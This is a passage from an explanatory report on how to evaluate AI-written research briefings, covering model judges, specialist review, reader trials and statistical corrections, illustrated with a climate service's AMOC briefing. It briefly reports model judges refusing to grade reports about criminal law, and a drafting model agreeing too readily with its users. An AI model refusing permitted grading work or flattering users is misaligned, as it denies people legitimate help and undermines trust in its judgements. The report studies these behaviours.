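Both results can hold at once because averaging reduces random error. Suppose one model writes better than another by 1 point out of 10, and a judge's error on a single text has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the judge scores one text from each model, it puts them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. This almost never happens when the scores are averaged over 100 texts per model. But if the models differ by only 0.1 points, even those averages are in the wrong order about 32% of the time. The models placed second to fifth in the study were about that close, averaging 6.83, 6.72, 6.69 and 6.62.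 As with the multiple-choice rankings, much of the near-perfect correlation comes from the wide range of models, the lowest of which averaged 1.22.

The judges also agreed less about better models. For DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average, the intraclass correlation was 0.38. Song and colleagues think judges rely on superficial signs of quality, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good texts. A simpler explanation is that correlations fall when the texts are similar in quality. The worst model also had one of the lowest levels of agreement, probably because nearly everything it wrote scored close to 1. Either way, a judge's mark for a single good briefing is less dependable than you would expect from the headline figure.

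Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove an error they share. One task was to write a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company. The text projected fast growth in after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, and both praised the formatting and the confident projections. When Song and colleagues made the judges write down background knowledge about the subject before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

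This extra step lowered agreement among the judges by 21% to 34% across texts from two models. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the earlier agreement was an illusion. But each judge was now also writing its own rubric, and graders with different rubrics will naturally agree less. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. The pitch is still a good example of the danger, because two judges from different developers agreed and were both wrong.

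Mukherjee and colleagues had three people and five model judges rate 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the model judges' ratings correlated with each other at 0.356 and the people's at 0.357, but the correlation between model judges and people was only 0.207. Random errors by the model judges would have made them disagree with each other too, so they apparently shared a standard that people don't use.

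On a separate set of health questions, 14 model judges chose the better of two answers. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.445) more than with people (kappa 0.128). Averaging more judges brought the result closer to the judges' common view but no closer to the human one. Training on human ratings made the judges use more of the scale but barely changed what they rewarded.

These languages are probably harder for models than English, so the gap may be smaller for an English briefing. The warning about panels of judges still applies. If the climate service adds two more model judges and all three agree, the verdict doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but an oceanographer could still disagree with it.

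### What goes wrong with long reports

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, assembled LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judgements on texts that average more than 9,000 tokens. The texts include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and fiction, and experts supplied the verdicts. Most of the tasks test whether the model judge prefers the same text as the expert.

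Across 32 combinations of judge and instructions, the average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from a coin toss. That comparison makes the judges look slightly worse than they are, because tied scores and failures to answer usually earned no credit. Failures to answer still matter in practice. Some prompts were too long for the model once they included a reference and a rubric, and some judges refused to grade reports about criminal law.

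Rubrics and references helped on some tasks. On 200 Chinese research reports stored as plain text, giving the judge a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. The 640 newer reports in their original format are probably closest to what the climate service would collect, and on those a rubric raised average accuracy only from 42% to 48%. On the medical reviews, the rubric made the judges slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell as texts got longer on three of the six sets, but not on the other three.

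In two examples, the judges gave high scores to reports that largely failed to answer the question. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. Most of the report, which ran to about 12,000 tokens, covered simulating fields in general, and only a few sentences addressed the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about a new communication method called Streamable HTTP, and the report described a different kind of streaming with a similar name. The judge missed the error and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

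*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors in 52 comparisons of research reports that at least two of three judges got wrong.

- In 33 cases, the judge preferred a report for qualities that the task's rubric did not cover.
- In four, the judge's own knowledge was missing or out of date, and it treated true statements as invented.
- In another four, it overlooked missing or fictitious references, often because the report was full of precise numbers.
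- In four more, it mistook length, headings and layout for substance.

The largest group is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears, because they worked without the rubric and had little way to tell which points it rewarded. The "correct" answers also came from other model judges that did use the rubric, and people then removed the cases they clearly disagreed with. So the figure mainly shows that a judge without a rubric will apply its own priorities, which is a good reason to supply one.

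The four cases of missing knowledge are more worrying for climate briefings. A judge trained before 2026 has no knowledge of Rahmstorf and Caesar's paper and might penalise the one candidate that cites it. The service can prevent this by putting the finding in the criterion or giving the judge the paper.

How the service asks for a verdict also matters. In Liu and colleagues' test, judges picked the better of two reports about 25 percentage points more often when they saw both side by side than when they scored each separately. DeepSeek-V3 was right 80.0% of the time side by side and 50.6% when scoring separately. The judges often gave separately scored reports 80 or 85 out of 100, so reports of different quality got equal marks. The judges in ClimateAgent and *ClimAgent* also mark each report separately, out of 10. On the *ClimAgent* scale, 7 to 8 means "Practical" and 9 to 10 means "Very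 practical", a distinction that even two specialists might draw differently.

Many judges favour one position on the page when they compare reports side by side. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different text. For fiction, this happened in 11% of pairs with Kimi-K2.6 and 79% with GPT-4o-mini. For medical reviews, the range was 21% to 56%. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory results as ties.

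### Which verdicts a model can give

The favourable and unfavourable results are fairly consistent with each other, given what the judges had to decide. Two of the studies also measured how much people agreed with each other on the same material, so the judges' agreement with people can be expressed as a share of the agreement among people.

| Study | What the judge decided | Judge with people | People with each other | Share |
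|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Whether a financial report meets a specific criterion | 0.694 | 0.622 | 112% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer meets the task's verifiable requirements | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer contains invented content | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether the language is acceptable | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

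Only the shares are roughly comparable across all the rows, because the first row gives kappas and the others give correlations. The languages and judges also differ. But the last three rows come from the same answers, the same people and the same five judges, and the share falls by 30 points from a requirement that anyone can verify to a matter of taste.

A yes/no criterion isn't necessarily easy to judge. The third row was also a yes/no question, but the judges did poorly on it, perhaps because a judge can't tell from the text alone whether something is invented and has to know the subject or look it up. Model judges are suited to criteria they can settle by finding something in the report or in a document the service supplies with it.

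Examples from the AMOC rubric are the criteria that state what a briefing must report about the RAPID trend, the heat-flow study and the objection to it. A judge can also check for reversed findings if it has the abstracts of the main papers. To catch references that don't exist, it needs a search tool, because its memory of recent work is unreliable. An oceanographer should decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, unless the check shows that the judge agrees with oceanographers on that criterion as closely as they agree with each other.

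A panel of model judges can help decide which of the remaining verdicts an oceanographer should see. In the finance study, the three models split on 616 of the 4,052 items, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. Where the models were unanimous, the analysts split on only 17%. When both groups were unanimous, their verdicts matched 98.67% of the time. It therefore makes sense for specialists to focus on split verdicts, but they should also read a random sample of the unanimous ones, since a mistake that all the judges share, like the one about the tutoring company, won't produce a split.

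## Having specialists review the reports

An oceanographer who settles a disagreement between model judges checks one passage against one criterion. If the same oceanographer read the whole briefing, they might also notice faults that the people who wrote the rubric did not expect. This is the main reason for the climate service to pay for specialist review, though the value of the review depends on what the service asks the specialist to do.

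### Four forms of review

- Rating by dimension: the specialist marks accuracy, completeness and other qualities separately, usually on a five-point scale. The service gets a profile of each candidate, but a 2 for completeness doesn't reveal what is missing.
- Blind pairwise choice: the specialist reads two briefings without knowing who wrote them and picks the better one. This is quick and produces a ranking, but both briefings may be unfit to send.
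- Marking of errors: the specialist lists what is wrong and where. The service can check each item and use the list again, though it still has to decide how many small errors equal a large one.
- Revision until the text is acceptable: the specialist corrects the briefing and keeps a record of the changes. The service ends up with a usable text and knows how much work it took. This costs the most, and the result depends on what the reviser will accept.

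### Short answers about climate

In late 2023, Bulian and colleagues combined ratings with error marking. They collected 300 questions, a third each from popular Google searches, a website that rebuts climate myths, and GPT-4, which wrote its questions from Wikipedia articles. They told seven models to answer each question in three or four sentences, but most averaged between four and five. Three people rated every answer on eight qualities. Four concern presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone), and four, which the researchers call epistemological, concern knowledge (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty).

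The 32 raters were specialists only in a loose sense. All had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field, which could be a social science, and 14 were under 25. Before rating, they completed a tutorial and passed a test on three seriously flawed answers. They rated each quality by marking their agreement with a statement, such as "The answer is clear and easy to understand", from 1 to 5. Anyone who disagreed had to choose a fault from a list, for example that the answer was too vague.

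GPT-4 scored 4.34 for clarity and 2.61 for completeness. In a repeat that November, after OpenAI had released a new version, its clarity score was unchanged and its completeness score rose to 2.72. ChatGPT came first of the seven models for style, clarity and correct language, but fifth for accuracy, sixth for specificity and last for completeness and uncertainty.

The short format explains some of this, since few writers could cover a disputed subject in four sentences. But the models also wasted the space they had. When asked whether an ice age is coming, one listed heatwaves, rising seas and changes in rainfall. The scores therefore don't show how the same models would have done with 1,500 words, which would have left room for the missing detail but also for repetition and contradiction.

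The repeat included a second prompt that described the qualities the raters would look for. With that prompt, GPT-4's completeness rose from 2.72 to 2.97 and its accuracy from 3.77 to 3.92, while its clarity fell from 4.34 to 4.24. The climate service should give every candidate the same description of a good briefing, or it may be comparing how well the models infer what the service wants.

### When a model helps the reviewer

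Raters in the main study had help from one-sentence critiques by GPT-4, shown beside most statements. For the four epistemological qualities, the critiques drew on Wikipedia passages. To measure the critiques' effect, Bulian and colleagues also gave GPT-4's answers to raters who had never seen such critiques, and to raters who had seen them in earlier studies but did not get them this time.

| Average rating of GPT-4's answers | Never saw critiques | Saw them only in earlier studies | Saw critiques |
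|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

Without critiques, raters score clarity and completeness almost equally. The contrast between good presentation and weak content therefore depends heavily on whether raters had critiques. Unaided raters may have missed real omissions because the text read well, or the critiques may have led the other raters to mark down acceptable answers.

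A further test supports the first explanation. The researchers wrote 30 answers, each with one deliberate fault. A majority of the three raters found 60% of the faults without critiques and 77% with them. But every answer had a fault, so the test couldn't measure how often a critique leads raters to see one that isn't there. The paper's illustration of the rating form includes an example of this risk, a GPT-4 critique that an answer about how much cows contribute to climate change leaves out changes in diet, which the question had not asked about.

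On the four epistemological qualities, the raters who had seen critiques before gave marks in between. They may have learned what to look for or absorbed GPT-4's standards. The climate service can keep the benefit and limit the risk by having the specialist mark a briefing alone first, then accept or reject each item on a model's list of possible faults. The service keeps both sets of marks.

Bulian and colleagues also had people check whether passages from Wikipedia supported the main claims in GPT-4's answers. These judgments had almost no correlation with the ratings for accuracy (0.03) or completeness (−0.02). Source checks can't detect omissions. One answer, for example, was fully supported but had an average completeness rating of 1.6. Searching beyond Wikipedia might have produced a stronger correlation with accuracy.

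### Revising a draft until 13 scientists accept it

The AMOC assessment by Buck and colleagues used the most demanding form of review. Over five weeks in November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists first edited an outline by Gemini, which the model then expanded into a draft of about 3,500 words. Groups of scientists revised the sections, and four people edited the combined text. The result had about 7,900 words and 67 references. The process took 104 versions and 46.5 hours of logged time, not counting any reading the scientists did outside the software.

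To measure how much of the draft survived, the researchers had Gemini match its sentences with those of the final text. Two sentences match if they express the same theme, and one of the researchers checked every match by hand. The paper defines two measures:

retention = matched draft sentences / all draft sentences = 123 / 131 = 93.9%  
intervention = 1 − (matched final sentences / all final sentences) = 1 − 120 / 288 = 58.3%.

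A retention of 93.9% means that the scientists kept nearly all of the draft's topics, not that they agreed with the draft. For example, one draft sentence recommended refining the statistical early warning signals of a collapse. Its match in the final text recommends moving beyond purely statistical signals, because they are prone to false alarms, and monitoring physical indicators such as the flow of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern boundary. The draft sentence counts as retained even though the scientists changed the advice.

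Buck and colleagues describe the 58.3% intervention figure as the share of content that the scientists contributed. The scientists decided what to add, but the AI generated about 80% of the revisions, so they did not write every added sentence themselves. The figure also depends on the report's length. If the scientists had kept all 131 draft sentences, and each had matched a different one of the 288 in the final text, intervention would still have been 1 − 131/288 = 54.5%. Most of the 58.3% could therefore come from the decision to write a longer report.

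The record of changes is more useful than either percentage. The draft had smoothed over conflicts to tell a single story, and the scientists restored them. They removed the claim of consensus, added the heat-flow evidence and lowered the confidence in human influence as the cause. The time log shows that this work was concentrated in the section on evidence for a slowdown, which took 14 hours 48 minutes (44% of all the time spent on sections) and 30 versions. The introduction took half an hour and two versions. A service with few specialist hours could reasonably leave the background to a model and have the specialists work on the disputed parts.

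This is a single case, with one group working on one topic. No second group wrote the same assessment without AI, so the claim that AI saved time depends on the participants' own estimate that such work usually takes 100 to 200 hours. The scientists also co-wrote the paper with staff of Google DeepMind, whose model they were using. Google's newer model replaced the older one after the outline, which makes it harder to say what caused the result.

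In a survey afterwards, 31% of the scientists thought the draft had anchored their thinking and 23% disagreed, but people may not notice what a draft kept them from considering. 62% had seen the model agree too readily with its users, which makes its second opinions doubtful. Two of the 13 thought the final report still needed work, so even this group did not fully agree on when a text is acceptable.

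### How far specialists disagree

Specialists' disagreements are easier to see when they grade separately, because joint revision ends in a single text that hides most of them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

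Three other sets of grades allow a rough comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues included 200 Chinese research reports that three experts had scored from 0 to 100 on qualities such as insight and readability. The climate raters recorded which faults they saw in GPT-4's answers.

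| What the graders decided | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Which of two research reports is better | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| How good a research report is | 68.4% | Not available |
| Whether a short climate answer fails to state uncertainty | 65.4% | 0.03 |

The first and last corrected figures are new calculations using the formula for Scott's pi. In the climate study, raters marked uncertainty as missing in about 77% of their ratings. Two raters who each marked it missing that often would agree 64% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of 65% is almost worthless as evidence about a single answer. Bulian and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.31 for this fault, but they would get that value by assuming 50% chance agreement. They warn against using three raters to judge individual answers and recommend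 the method only for comparing models, where averaging over 300 questions removes much of the scatter.

Harsh grading by individual physicians explains very little of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation to the physician's identity and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement about the same answer. Removing the verdicts of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians lowered the rate of split verdicts by only 0.06 percentage points. The climate service would therefore gain little by identifying a lenient or severe oceanographer and adjusting that person's marks.

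Missing information has a larger effect on whether graders agree. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and that a good answer should say so.

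This is encouraging for the AMOC briefing, because oceanographers who disagree about the slowdown may still agree about whether a briefing describes the dispute fairly. It should help to tell the reviewers who the reader is, what they already know, how long the text should be and the date up to which it should cover the research. This won't remove most of the disagreement, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

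### Mistakes and differences of view

Two specialists can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they value different things, and you can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Suppose one report in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs, close to the 71.4% in the table. The majority of three is right 92% of the time, so adding experts is well worth the money. But the same agreement rate could arise if some experts prefer depth and others prefer brevity, and then the majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

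The results by subject suggest that taste explains part of the disagreement. Agreement on the pairs was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476), and lowest for the arts (0.348).

Specialists also make many outright mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts with doctoral-level training checked important and risky claims in AI-written reports. They worked in areas where they had published as first author, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They still got only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers right. *DeepFact* concludes that a single expert's labels, made in limited time, are unreliable, and that finding several experts for every claim is impractical because expertise is narrow.

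Specialists may not agree with their own earlier verdicts either. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time when they saw a sample again.

Agreement with a model judge can depend on how closely the reviewer's field matches the report. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared specialists, whose field closely matched a report, with experts from nearby fields. When they disagreed with a model judge, both groups kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. The specialists tended to call the difference subjective, while the other experts deferred to the model more often. The judge's scores also correlated better with the other experts' scores than with the specialists'. If the service checks its model judge against a general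 climate scientist, the agreement may look better than it would with someone who studies the AMOC.

The service can ask each reviewer to give a short reason for their rating and point to the passage concerned, which helps separate mistakes from differences of view. If an oceanographer claims that a briefing misreports the RAPID trend, someone can check the paper, but no document can settle whether the heat-flow study gets too much space. The reviewers should first see each other's reasons, since one of them may have overlooked something. If they still disagree, the service should record both ratings instead of averaging them, because a briefing rated 5 and 1 is very different for a buyer from one that both specialists rate 3.

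When the service needs a single verdict, a third specialist can adjudicate. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of the reasoning in research reports, the adjudicator reread the whole case, including the rubric, both reports and the annotators' reasons. Rereading everything takes longer than just casting a deciding vote, but it can catch a mistake that both of the first reviewers made.

### Cost, fatigue and fluent prose

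*ReportLogic* paid annotators about $28 per case to compare two long reports against a rubric. That is far more than the roughly $1.50 per question in LEXRUBRIC, and probably closer to what careful reading costs. Revision takes the longest, and the AMOC assessment took nearly ten minutes of logged time per sentence of the final text.

Researchers often save money by using very few reviewers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded models' answers about health. In 22 of them, only one or two people did the grading. Most panels came from a single medical specialty, and researchers commonly used five-point scales or their own rubrics. The limitation the studies reported most often was the graders' subjectivity.

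Reviewers may mark more generously as they tire, although none of the studies described here measured how tiredness affects judgement. In the climate study, raters spent longer on low marks than on high ones, partly because they had to name a fault when they gave a low mark, so a tired reviewer can finish sooner by being generous. Giving each reviewer the briefings in a different random order stops one candidate from always coming last. Including one briefing twice, early and late, shows whether a reviewer's standards have changed.

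The service should remove model names and put every briefing in the same layout to reduce the influence of a model's reputation. Fluent prose is harder to guard against because blinding can't hide style, and the high marks from the unaided climate raters suggest that reviewers can mistake a confident, tidy text for a complete one. It is probably better to ask for errors and omissions first and an overall mark last, so that reviewers have to look for problems before forming a general impression. Omissions are easier to notice if reviewers first read a list of the main papers on the subject.

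New reviewers should train on the same kind of material they will review. The deliberately damaged briefings used to test a rubric can also test a new reviewer. The test should include a few undamaged briefings too, or the reviewer will learn to expect damage in every one.

Reviewers should also judge only what they are competent to judge. Yang and colleagues criticise studies in which clinicians decided whether patients would understand an answer. An oceanographer is likewise a poor judge of whether an official could follow a briefing. The service can ask its own officials instead.

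### Whether the report helps its reader

Even an official who finds a briefing clear may misunderstand it. The most direct test is to give the text to its intended readers and measure what they do with it. A medical study shows why this matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems such as gallstones or pneumonia, and asked them to name possible causes and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use, mostly web searches.

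Given the full description, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next.

The transcripts show two places where information was lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, which has no parallel for an official who simply receives a briefing. The second loss came after the chatbots replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but in roughly half of those the user still didn't give it as an answer. The chatbots had suggested 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing among them. A briefing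 that lists every possible reason for a change in the AMOC, without indicating which ones the evidence favours, could fail an official in the same way.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did badly on different cases than people did. The chatbots date from 2024, and current ones may explain themselves better, but a service still needs to test real officials to find out what they understand.

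*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of biology tasks, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

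That is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. Growing cells succeeded for 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Like the medical study, the trial shows that a strong benchmark score poorly predicts how much a model helps its user. It also shows why it helps to choose outcomes that a fair share of participants will reach.

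For the AMOC briefing, the service could randomly give each official a text by one of two finalists, a text by a specialist, or half an hour with a search engine. It would then ask the officials whether the circulation is slowing, how sure scientists are, what they disagree about and whether they think people are the only cause. With about 90 officials in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who answer well. Few services could recruit that many, but having five or six officials each explain the briefing to an oceanographer in their own words would probably reveal a sentence that misleads officials, though every specialist had read it correctly.

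## Planning an evaluation with limited expert time

Suppose the climate service has narrowed its shortlist to two models, A and B, based on price, and its specialists can spare 160 hours to help decide which one should draft briefings. Before anyone reads a draft, the service should decide how large a difference in quality would change its choice, and which faults would rule a model out regardless of its score. For instance, if B costs twice as much as A, the service might want B only if it scores at least 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If the service doesn't set this figure in advance, it can easily find reasons to prefer whichever model scored higher.

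The service should also decide what each method is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score automatically. The guidance comes from government bodies in nine countries and the EU.

| Method | Qualities it registers | Cost | Repeatability | Characteristic error |
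|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Accuracy on single facts, some specificity | Almost no specialist time if a test exists | Exact marking, though a model may answer differently next time | Passes a model that recognises facts but writes poor briefings |
| Reference-based scoring | Accuracy, specificity and completeness, as far as the reference goes; source checks add traceable sources | One specialist text per topic, possibly ten hours or more, then little | High with the same reference, lower with another specialist's | Marks down true material that the reference lacks |
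| Rubric grading by a model judge | Any quality with a criterion, most dependably those a judge can settle by finding a passage | 3 to 28 hours per topic for detailed criteria, then little | 9% of verdicts varied across three runs in a financial test | Misses faults that no criterion covers, and repeats the judge's bias in every report |
| Specialist review | All seven, though officials are better judges of clarity | About $28 per pair of long reports in one study, and the same again for every new model | Two physicians split on 22.5% of medical verdicts | Overlooks omissions in fluent text, or treats a preference as a fault |

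To choose once between two models on 20 topics, specialists could read all 40 briefings in less time than it would take to write 20 detailed rubrics. A model judge is worth setting up if the service needs to grade hundreds of briefings or expects to test new models every few months. The plan below assumes that it does, and that each model writes on the same 500 topics.

### Four stages

1. **Multiple-choice screen (no specialist hours).** The service rejects a model only if it falls far behind every comparable one. A weak score in one subject, such as ice, is a reason to add topics on ice to the later stages. Otherwise the scores play no further part.
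2. **Source checks on every briefing (10 hours).** A specialist reads some of the claims that the automatic check flags and some of the others. If a model repeatedly invents references, the service should stop and find out whether the search tool was working before it rejects the model. If most of the flagged claims turn out to have support, the checker needs repair before its results count.
3. **Rubric grading of every briefing (20 hours).** Specialists write the rubric and test it, and a model judge applies it. If the judge misses faults that the specialists planted in a test briefing, they take over the criteria concerned. If both models fail the essential criteria on most topics, neither is ready, and the service should change its instructions or the documents it supplies before it spends any more specialist time.
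4. **Specialist review (130 hours).** Specialists read both models' briefings on 60 randomly chosen topics, at an hour per briefing, and spend the last ten hours on the five topics where a mistake would do most harm. A reversed finding in one of those five should at least stop the service from sending that model's drafts out unread, even if its average is excellent.

Twenty hours isn't enough to write separate criteria for 500 topics, so this rubric has to use general criteria and a few for each type of briefing. The judge will therefore miss many omissions that a specialist would notice, and its scores will probably be too high.

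The judge's instructions can be simple. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of prompting a judge on four sets of expert-graded answers. A single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting up the criteria or having software optimise the prompt did worse. In several cases the simple method was as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

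Any test of the judge should use briefings written by A and B. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, model judges agreed with people less often when comparing only the best systems than when comparing very different ones. A judge that passed a test on a mixture of good and terrible reports may therefore be little help in choosing between two good ones.

The service must keep the five high-stakes topics out of the averages. It chose them because they are unusual, so including them with the 60 random topics would make the sample unrepresentative of the 500.

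### Correcting a judge's average

Say that the judge gives A's 500 briefings an average of 0.72. On the 60 that specialists also read, the judge's average is 0.70 and the specialists' is 0.61. The judge is too generous by 0.09, so the service subtracts that from the overall average:

0.72 − (0.70 − 0.61) = 0.63.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The specialists' own average of 0.61 is a fair estimate, but it depends on which 60 topics were drawn. The judge scored those 60 slightly lower than the full set, which suggests that A did a little worse on them than usual. The corrected figure accounts for that.

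The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, has one part for each set of grades. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, and the differences between judge and specialists have one of 0.15, it is

√(0.18² / 500 + 0.15² / 60) = 0.021.

If the specialists' grades have a standard deviation of 0.20, using those 60 grades alone gives 0.20 / √60 = 0.026. (The first formula assumes that the 60 are separate from the 500. Allowing for the overlap here would lower the result only to 0.020.)

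The 500 automatic grades make the 60 specialist grades about as informative as 91 specialist grades alone. This is a useful but small gain, and grading thousands more briefings automatically would add little, because about 85% of the remaining variance comes from the 60 specialist grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a ceiling. For yes/no verdicts, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', no unbiased correction can multiply the value of a random sample of expert grades by more than

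1 / (1 − ρ²).

If the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, the ceiling is a factor of 2. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%, so the invented example is at the favourable end. The ceiling doesn't apply where judging is much easier than writing, as it may be for a criterion that only requires finding a figure in the text.

The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of about 0.69 between judge and specialists. At 0.4, with the same spread of scores, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.028, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Correlations that low are realistic, since Mukherjee and colleagues found about 0.4 between judges and individual raters even on verifiable requirements. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

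estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all reports − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends mainly on the correlation. In the example, a λ of about 0.69 is best, and it gives an estimate of 0.62 with a standard error just under 0.020. At a correlation of 0.4, even with the best λ and unlimited automatic grading, 60 specialist grades would give only as much precision as 71 specialist grades alone.

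Each model needs its own correction. Suppose the judge gives B an average of 0.70 overall and 0.69 on the 60 topics, where specialists give it 0.64. B's corrected score is 0.65, so B now leads A by 0.02 instead of trailing by 0.02. Both leads are too small to trust, but the judge's bias alone changed the order.

A high rate of agreement doesn't rule this out. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts on 85% of verdicts can still misstate a model's score by 15 percentage points in either direction. If it overrates one model and underrates the other, it could rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart. That is a worst case, but it is why the service needs specialist grades for both finalists.

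### When the verdicts are yes or no

An older correction works from the judge's two error rates. Let p be the share of criteria the judge passes, q₁ the share of true passes that it recognises, and q₀ the share of true failures that it recognises. The corrected pass rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the table of 100 criteria near the start, the judge recognised 75 of the expert's 80 passes and 10 of the 20 failures, so q₁ is 0.94 and q₀ is 0.50. If the judge passes 85% of one model's criteria and 75% of another's, the corrected rates are 80% and 57%. A lenient judge can therefore hide much of the difference between two models, as this one does by passing half of the weaker model's extra failures.

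Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older method in large samples, provided that the experts grade a random sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the older method because it can remain unbiased when the expert sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The service draws its sample at random, so it should use prediction-powered inference. The older method would be useful if the service had to rely on last year's specialist grades.

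Both methods still need a fairly large sample of expert labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, a 95% interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 expert labels.

Without correction, the usual margin of error is misleading because it ignores the choice of judge and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that this made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Grading more items doesn't reduce the error from those choices. On a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts halved the standard error at nine times the cost, while a design that cost 120 times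 as much reduced it by only another 5%. A small pilot with several judges would show whether the service's own scores depend as heavily on the choice of judge.

### How many topics it takes to separate two models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. If both models write on the same topics, a simplified version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

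where d is the smallest difference the service wants to detect and s is the standard deviation, across topics, of the difference between the two models' scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 because some topics are harder for both models, then s is also 0.20.

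| Difference to detect | Topics, if both models write on the same ones | Topics per model, if they write on different ones |
|---|---|---|
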